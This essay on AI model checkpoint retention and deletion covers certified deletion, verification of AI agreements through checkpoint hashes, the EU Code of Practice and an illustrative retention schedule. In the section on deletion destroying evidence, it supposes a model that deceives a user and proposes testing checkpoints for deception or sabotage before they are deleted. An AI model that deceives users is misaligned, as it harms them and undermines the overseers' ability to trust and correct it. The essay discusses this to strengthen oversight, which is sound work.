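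The scheme proves that a recipient has given up an encrypted copy. With model weights, however, the laboratory is the sender, and the regulator wants to know about the laboratory's own copy. The laboratory trained the model on ordinary processors, so it had a readable copy before it could encrypt anything, and the scheme does not cover that copy.

The quantum scheme could in principle help when a custodian stores a sealed copy for a court and never receives the key. Encrypting all 758 GB this way would take at least 6 trillion qubits. The laboratory could use far fewer by encrypting the weights normally and applying the quantum scheme only to the 256-bit key that decrypts them. But the custodian would have to preserve the qubits for the whole lawsuit, perhaps years, and the best quantum memories last for hours.

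*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) later extended the idea to public-key encryption and to senders who can use only ordinary communication. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) discusses schemes that let a computer work on data while they remain encrypted. A cloud provider might one day use something similar to run a model it can't read and then prove that it has deleted its copy, though the laboratory would still have the original.

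### The Guardian's hard drives

In 2013, the British government threatened legal action against the Guardian over files from Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor. That July, staff at the newspaper's London office used angle grinders and drills to destroy computer equipment that had held the files. Two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched, took notes and photographed the remains. Alan Rusbridger, the newspaper's editor, had already told officials that copies existed abroad, and the Guardian continued its reporting from New York.

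This was nearly the best possible evidence about those computers, because experts from the other side were in the room and didn't have to trust any software. It also removed the copy that British officials said they feared foreign spies might reach. But it had no effect on the copies in other countries, and everyone present knew that.

Inspectors at a data centre could watch a laboratory shred its drives. They would need a list of every drive that had ever held the weights, with serial numbers to check against the drives being shredded. If the laboratory left one drive off the list, the inspectors could correctly report that every listed drive had been destroyed, even though the unlisted drive might still hold a copy.

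Witnessed destruction works better for objects that are hard to make. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Inspectors can also monitor the factories needed to replace missiles, but anyone with another copy of a file can put it on a new drive in a few minutes.

### Proofs of unlearning are about something else

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples from a model without deleting the model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their data. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that users can't confirm the removal by inspecting the model's weights, and defines a cryptographic proof for the company to provide.

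A proof of unlearning could be valid even if the company still had the old model. If the company removed one person's data from its current weights but kept a checkpoint from before the removal, that checkpoint would still reflect the data. A regulator who wants the data's influence gone therefore also needs the earlier checkpoints deleted, and the proof of unlearning isn't evidence of that.

### AI agreements that depend on old checkpoints

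Researchers who study how governments could verify an agreement on AI often want developers to keep checkpoints, or at least their hashes. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and influential example, proposes that AI chips occasionally record a hash of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the owner would have to match the recorded hashes to a training run it had declared.

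A verifier can check the declaration by repeating part of the run. It loads a checkpoint, trains it on the declared data for a few hundred steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) both include partial re-running among their methods. In both, the re-run would take place on computers that the two sides trust not to leak the model.

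At 32 bytes each, hashes of all 1,800 checkpoints from the flagship's main training would fit in 58 KB, and a thief could learn nothing useful from them. But nobody can resume training from a hash, so a developer has to keep some complete checkpoints, including the optimizer state, for as long as a verifier might ask for them.

Keeping only the milestones would make each check take about ten times as much computing, because a verifier examining a random stretch of 250 steps would have to start from the previous milestone and repeat 2,375 extra steps on average. Small numerical differences would also have more steps over which to grow, so the verifier would need software that produces identical results every time, or an agreed margin of error. Saving only the 16-bit weights of each milestone would work even less well, since the missing optimizer state affects every step that follows.

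Cankaya's proposal would require developers to give hashes of all checkpoints, and of the training data used between them, to at least one independent verifier. The developer would keep the checkpoints and data, and the verifier could ask for a random part of them at any later date. A developer that couldn't produce that part or recreate it exactly would fail the check. Cankaya also wants verifiers to be able to re-examine old records with better software. That makes cheating harder, but developers would have no natural point at which they could delete the records, and a thief could use the checkpoints for as long as they were kept.

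*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording similar hashes of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and have a secure facility check them. The record is meant to stop a developer from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but it could also support a claim of deletion. If it began before the first checkpoint, an auditor could trace every copy that had left over the network, such as the ones the K2 Team's scheduled job sent to Amazon S3. Inspectors could then follow up those copies and wipe everything in the building at once, provided guards had stopped people from carrying drives out.

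This is probably the closest an outsider could get to proof, but nobody can apply it to a model that already exists. It works much better for a research model that stays in one building than for a commercial model on many companies' servers. The laboratory also has to destroy the traffic record it kept to answer the auditor's questions, because that record would include a complete copy of the weights if they ever passed through a monitored cable.

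### Agreements that would destroy weights

Destroying weights plays a small part in these proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is among the most restrictive. Its two main parts, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), are controls on chips and restrictions on research, both of which limit what developers can build next. Cankaya's sample rules would ban the use of unapproved models, even inside the company that made them, but wouldn't require anyone to delete them. In their appendix, Scher and Thiergart imagine a future that includes deleting every copy of one AI system.

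Chips are a practical focus for governments because few companies can make them, and running them in large numbers takes buildings and a lot of electricity. The flagship's weights, by contrast, fit on a pocket-sized drive. An agreement that controlled chips could stop a country from using hidden weights on a large scale even if inspectors never found the drive.

Monitoring chip use would offer less protection against a model that is dangerous even when run on a small scale. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, but running the flagship model takes only about ten. If a model could help a small group build a biological weapon, governments would want its weights deleted.

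If inspectors need the checkpoints to establish how a developer trained the model, the developer should destroy them only after that check and keep only their hashes. If a copy turned up later, a matching hash would show that it was one of the files the developer claimed to have destroyed. A thief could prevent a match by changing a single bit, and a compressed copy wouldn't match either, so investigators would also have to compare the weights with any surviving reference copy or test how the model behaves.

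Since inspectors can't prove that no drive is hidden, the agreement has to make hiding one a bad gamble. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography for this. A party that needs to keep its cheating secret is deterred if

p × C > G

where *p* is the chance of discovery, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. The people involved may contribute more to *p* than any device. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work make up three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, and unlike the technical layers, they need little preparation.

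The chance that an insider reveals a hidden copy depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only two people know, it is about 10%. RAND's limit of 20 people able to copy the weights makes theft less likely, but also leaves fewer people who could reveal that the laboratory had kept a copy.

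## A retention schedule for checkpoints

If a developer doesn't decide in advance when to delete checkpoints, an engineer will probably delete whatever is easiest to find when a disk fills up. Records managers avoid this with a retention schedule, a written rule that states how long an organization keeps each class of record, why, and how it destroys the record afterwards.

Two developers have published parts of a retention schedule. The K2 Team has separate rules for rolling and milestone checkpoints and gives a reason for each, but *K2-Horizon* gives no end date for keeping the milestones and no rule for deleting the copies in Amazon S3. Anthropic's promise to preserve models covers only retired ones and sets a minimum period but no maximum.

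### How records managers write one

Each entry in a retention schedule lists the class of record, the event that starts the retention period, how long the period lasts and why, the method of disposal, the person responsible and any exceptions.

For checkpoints, the most important part of a retention schedule is the event that starts the retention period. The US National Archives issues General Records Schedules for records common to most federal agencies. Under the entry for system backups, an agency may destroy an incremental backup once a full backup has superseded it, and a full backup once staff have verified the second full backup made after it, provided the agency no longer needs either to restore the system. The entry sets no number of days. A rolling checkpoint is the same kind of record, because a developer needs it until there are newer ones that work. If a bucket's lifecycle rule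 deleted checkpoints after 14 days and training stopped for three weeks, the rule would delete the only checkpoints from which the run could resume. The software that monitors the run should trigger the deletion instead.

ISO 15489 is the international standard for records management. Under its first edition, from 2001, organizations should authorize every destruction, spare records involved in a pending lawsuit or investigation, and destroy all copies, including security and backup copies. The last rule amounts to the same test used here for checkpoints, which count as deleted only when the last recoverable copy is gone.

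Records managers mostly worry about destroying something too early, so many entries in the General Records Schedules let an agency keep a record longer if it has a business use for it. The same clause would make a schedule for checkpoints ineffective, because someone in a large laboratory can nearly always think of a use. A checkpoint that a thief could run needs a latest deletion date as well as an earliest one.

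### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI specifies how long developers must protect weights. Companies sign it voluntarily, and according to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may show which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

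A company that signs the Code promises to protect a model until it publishes the parameters or has "securely deleted" them. The glossary doesn't define that phrase. The sensible reading is that the duty lasts as long as any recoverable copy exists, so a developer that deletes a model from its cluster but leaves it in a backup must keep protecting the backup.

The duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The glossary treats each version of a model separately for this comparison, so a developer could argue that an early checkpoint is exempt even though the finished model is not. However, the Code leaves open whether a checkpoint counts as a version. When the K2 Team published its flagship model, it may also have exempted other companies from protecting weaker models.

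The exemption doesn't specify how to compare capabilities. Another part of the Code has a stricter comparison for deciding whether one model is about as safe as another. The first must score no higher than the second on tests of both general ability and the specific risk, with a margin for error. A developer would be wise to apply this comparison before relaxing the protection of an old checkpoint.

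Under the Code, signatories should also keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased parameters. A developer needs this list to delete every copy of a checkpoint on schedule. Signatories should encrypt stored parameters with at least 256-bit security and decrypt them only into memory that doesn't persist. A developer that encrypted a checkpoint this way from the first save would have met the main condition for deleting it by destroying its key. The Code lets companies use other measures that achieve the same objectives, so not every signatory will have encrypted its checkpoints this way.

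### Periods that apply to paperwork

Several AI rules require documents to be kept for a set number of years, and a developer could easily mistake one of these rules for a duty to keep model weights.

| Rule | What the developer keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
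| EU Code | Records of serious incidents | 5 years after the incident or the document, whichever is later |
| California's frontier AI law | The full text of safety documents it published with redactions | 5 years |

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but not how long they keep them. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep safety protocols and test records for as long as they deployed a model, plus five years. Lawmakers have since rewritten the act to follow California's law more closely.

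A developer that deletes a model two years after release must therefore still keep a detailed description of its architecture for another eight years. The description deserves its own protection while any copy of the weights survives, because someone who steals the weights needs to know the architecture to run them.

Under the British government's voluntary code on AI cyber security, from January 2025, developers should securely dispose of models and training data when they transfer them to another organization, and securely delete the relevant data when they decommission a model. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification later that year. The disposal principle is clearest for released models. It gives little guidance on the far more numerous checkpoints saved while training them, because no model is transferred or decommissioned when a training run moves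 past a rolling checkpoint.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for RAND's highest security level. This preliminary draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it has no rule on how long to keep a copy of the weights or how to delete one. The omission may be temporary, because the draft supplements NIST's catalogue of security controls, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to map it to a US military baseline for classified systems. NIST's catalogue already has controls on storage media, including sanitization.

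The draft would still change where copies can exist. Systems that handle the weights of a covered model (one the developer has decided needs this protection) would sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. This would rule out scheduled uploads to Amazon S3, like the K2 Team's.

Moving checkpoints between enclaves creates another kind of copy. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a checkpoint has to travel on encrypted physical media. A developer that sent one milestone a week to a second site would load drives 52 times in a year. Staff could wipe and reuse a handful of drives, but if they kept every loaded drive "just in case", the second site would have 52 extra checkpoint copies by the end of the year. A schedule should therefore list each transport drive as a separate copy, with a short retention period that ends once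 the receiving site has checked the files.

Thiergart and colleagues also want two people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian, to authorize sensitive operations on weights and on the keys that protect them. They leave each organization to decide which operations are sensitive. Destroying a key should be one of them, since a single mistake or malicious act could otherwise erase a model.

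The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, wants laboratories to be able to activate this level of security within six months of choosing to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of it. A laboratory that made the switch would have six months to find every old copy of its covered models and either move it into an enclave or destroy it. This would be far easier if the laboratory had been deleting copies all along.

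### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an original illustration that no developer or regulator has adopted. It is for a company that keeps its weights secret and trains a model like the K2-Horizon flagship.

| Class | What the developer keeps | Until when | Who approves deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | Weights and optimizer state | The run is 5,000 steps further on, or the next stage passes its first evaluation | Nobody; the training software deletes it |
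| Milestone | Weights; optimizer state only during the stage | Six months after release, or retirement for the last one before each change of data | Head of the training run |
| Abandoned branch | Weights of the newest checkpoint on the branch | The new attempt has passed the same step and its next evaluation, or 90 days at most | Safety staff |
| Released model | Weights, plus compressed builds while in use | No fixed date; a danger review every year | Two people, one a senior executive |
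| Evidence | One sealed copy of the exact version | 30 days after the hold or investigation ends | Legal team |
| Research copy | Weights | 90 days after copying, renewable once | The researcher's manager |

For the last stage of training, which has no next stage, the rolling checkpoints go 14 days after release.

A rolling window of 5,000 steps covers the flagship's deepest rollback and all the checkpoints in its final average, and it always includes a milestone. It holds 5,000/250 + 1 = 21 checkpoints, or about 96 TB.

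A developer can delete the optimizer state from milestones when a stage ends, because the K2 Team began phase 2 from the weights alone. The six-month period comes from the EU Code, which generally requires signatories to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. By then, evaluators have examined the model twice and have had time to ask for an earlier version. The developer keeps the last milestone before each change of data longer, in case a regulator orders it to delete everything built on a disputed dataset. Once the model is retired, hardly anyone would want to retrain it.

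An abandoned branch is no longer useful for training once the new attempt has passed the point where the old one failed. The evaluation is meant to catch a drop in ability that the loss doesn't show. The flagship's 43 rollbacks in main training and mid-training would have left about 640 abandoned checkpoints if each had been as deep as the deepest in its stage. Keeping only one from each branch leaves at most 43, and fewer as the new attempts succeed.

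Released weights have no fixed end date because deletion is irreversible and storage costs a few dollars a year. A yearly review can still order them destroyed if the model is dangerous. The developer deletes compressed builds at retirement because it can make them again. The 30-day period for evidence matches the one in the FTC's order against Drizly. The retention period for a research copy starts when the copying finishes, not at its last use, so reading it regularly can't extend the period as it can in scratch space.

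Every date in the table is the date by which the last recoverable copy must be gone. The developer has to start earlier, by the longest delay among its copies:

t_start = t_deadline − max(delay₁, delay₂, …, delayₙ)

Google Cloud's default soft delete and its contractual limit together give Google up to 187 days to delete data. Six months is at most 184 days, so a developer that relied on Google's deletion promise would have to start deleting milestones before it released the model. The developer could instead meet every deadline in the table by destroying encryption keys, with one key for each milestone and one for each batch of rolling checkpoints, because AWS's shortest waiting period for deleting a key is seven days.

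### How many copies of the flagship would remain

The flagship would have 109 milestones. Phase 1 yields 42 and phase 2 yields 48, the last of which is the average that mid-training started from. Mid-training yields 13, including the final checkpoint of each of its four stages. A strict 5,000-step rule would have kept nothing from the third stage, which lasted only 3,500 steps. Post-training adds the five specialist models and the model the team merged from them.

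Seven of the 109 checkpoints come just before a change of data or training method. They are the last checkpoint from each of the two main phases and the four mid-training stages, plus the merged model.

The count below assumes two copies of every milestone and released file, ten research copies at the time of release, and retirement after two years. It also assumes that a lawsuit begins nine months after release and ends in the fourth year. The released files are the final weights and two compressed builds. The count leaves out the servers that run the model for customers.

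| Copies left after release | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Milestone | 218 | 14 | 0 |
| Abandoned branch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Released model | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Research copy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All classes | 234 | 21 | 2 |
| Storage without optimizer state | 175 TB | 14 TB | 1.5 TB |
| Storage if milestones kept their optimizer state | 987 TB | 52 TB | 1.5 TB |

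A developer that saved at the same rate and never deleted anything would have 2,028 checkpoints from main training and mid-training. With two copies of each, it would hold 4,056 copies on each of the three dates, taking up 18.5 PB with optimizer state or 3.1 PB without it. Abandoned branches would add to these totals.

Dropping the optimizer state saves more than 800 TB in the first month, but the number of copies a thief could use stays at 234. The six-month limit on milestones accounts for almost all of the drop from 234 to 21, so researchers would oppose that limit most strongly.

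The table includes only copies the developer has listed. If a researcher made an eleventh copy without telling anyone, it would still exist after five years and would be harder to notice than before, because staff would believe only two remained. The schedule should therefore include a search of all storage for unlisted copies, perhaps every quarter.

### Researchers can't foresee what they will need

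The K2-Horizon runs give this objection some support. Before mid-training, the K2 Team averaged four late checkpoints of the 3.7B and 7B models, spaced 4,000 steps apart. Three of the four fell between milestones, and a 5,000-step window would have deleted two of them before the team could average them.

That need was foreseeable, because the averaging was part of the training plan. Lengthening the window as a stage nears its end would meet it. Covering 12,000 steps takes 49 checkpoints instead of 21, which temporarily adds 127 TB for a model the size of the flagship. For unplanned needs, any researcher should be able to turn a rolling checkpoint into a milestone before the software deletes it, by giving a reason and a name.

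During training and for six months after release, repairing a mistaken deletion also takes fairly little compute. A researcher can train forward from the previous milestone for at most 5,000 steps, about 1.1% of the main training, to get a close but not exact copy of the lost checkpoint. After six months, the gaps between surviving checkpoints grow to as much as 240,000 steps, and few developers would spend the compute to fill one.

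A researcher in 2032 with a new method for tracing the origin of a behaviour would want all 109 milestones, but they would already have been deleted. No rule can meet the needs of methods that don't exist yet. But once an open model has matched the developer's model on every dangerous skill, the developer could lift the six-month limit for that model and keep its milestones for research.

### Deletion can destroy evidence of misbehaviour

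Suppose a user reports nine months after release that a model deceived them in a way that caused serious harm. Under the EU Code, the developer must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safety measures that failed. The developer can study the model's behaviour using the released weights, but can't tell from them when in training that behaviour began. The milestone checkpoints that could have shown this were deleted three months earlier.

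A schedule also gives an excuse to a company that would rather not learn about problems with its models. Managers could let an automatic job delete, on the scheduled date, a checkpoint that might reveal a problem, and truthfully say they had followed the rule.

Testing checkpoints before deletion solves part of this problem. The developer would run a fixed set of safety tests on every milestone and on the last checkpoint of every abandoned branch. It would keep the results, a sample of outputs and a hash of the files for ten years, the period the EU Code already requires for descriptions of evaluations. If a test finds deception or sabotage, the software moves the checkpoint to the evidence class. The stored results won't cover anything the tests left out, so someone also needs the power to stop a deletion.

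That person shouldn't work for the team that trained the model. The EU Code already describes a suitable role, an executive who monitors the management of serious risks and isn't responsible for research or products. This executive, any member of the safety staff and any outside evaluator could each pause a deletion for 30 days without having to prove anything. Each pause would cover a named checkpoint, so nobody could freeze the whole schedule, and only the executive could extend it.

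People can pause a deletion only if they hear about it in time, so the software should publish a list inside the company two weeks before it deletes milestones or abandoned branches. Rolling checkpoints are too numerous for this. A staff member who notices something strange in one has to act before the software deletes it, so the people who watch the run need easy access to the button for keeping a checkpoint.

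### Exceptions accumulate

Each pause, promotion and renewal keeps a copy past its date. If staff grant *e* exceptions a month, each lasts *P* months, and a fraction *r* of them win renewal whenever they come up, the number in force settles at about

N = e × P / (1 − r)

With five new exceptions a month and a term of three months, the number in force settles at 15 if nobody renews, 30 if half win renewal each time, and 150 if nine in ten do. If exceptions have no end date, the number keeps growing and reaches 300 after five years. An expiry date is therefore not enough, because a manager who approves every renewal will undo most of its effect.

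Limiting each exception to one renewal caps the number at 30 in this example, even if every holder asks for more time. The developer can also set a company-wide ceiling of, say, 20 exceptions, so that anyone who wants another has to persuade a colleague to give one up. Researchers would dislike this, but only they know which of their old checkpoints they could do without.

A ceiling can't apply to checkpoints kept as evidence, because a court won't accept a full quota as a reason for deleting one. Instead, the legal team should review every hold each quarter to check whether the case is still open and whether one sealed copy could replace several. Staff may also try to avoid the ceiling by labelling a checkpoint they want to keep as evidence. To prevent this, the schedule can require a case number or incident report for each item in the evidence class and bar researchers from using anything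 in it.
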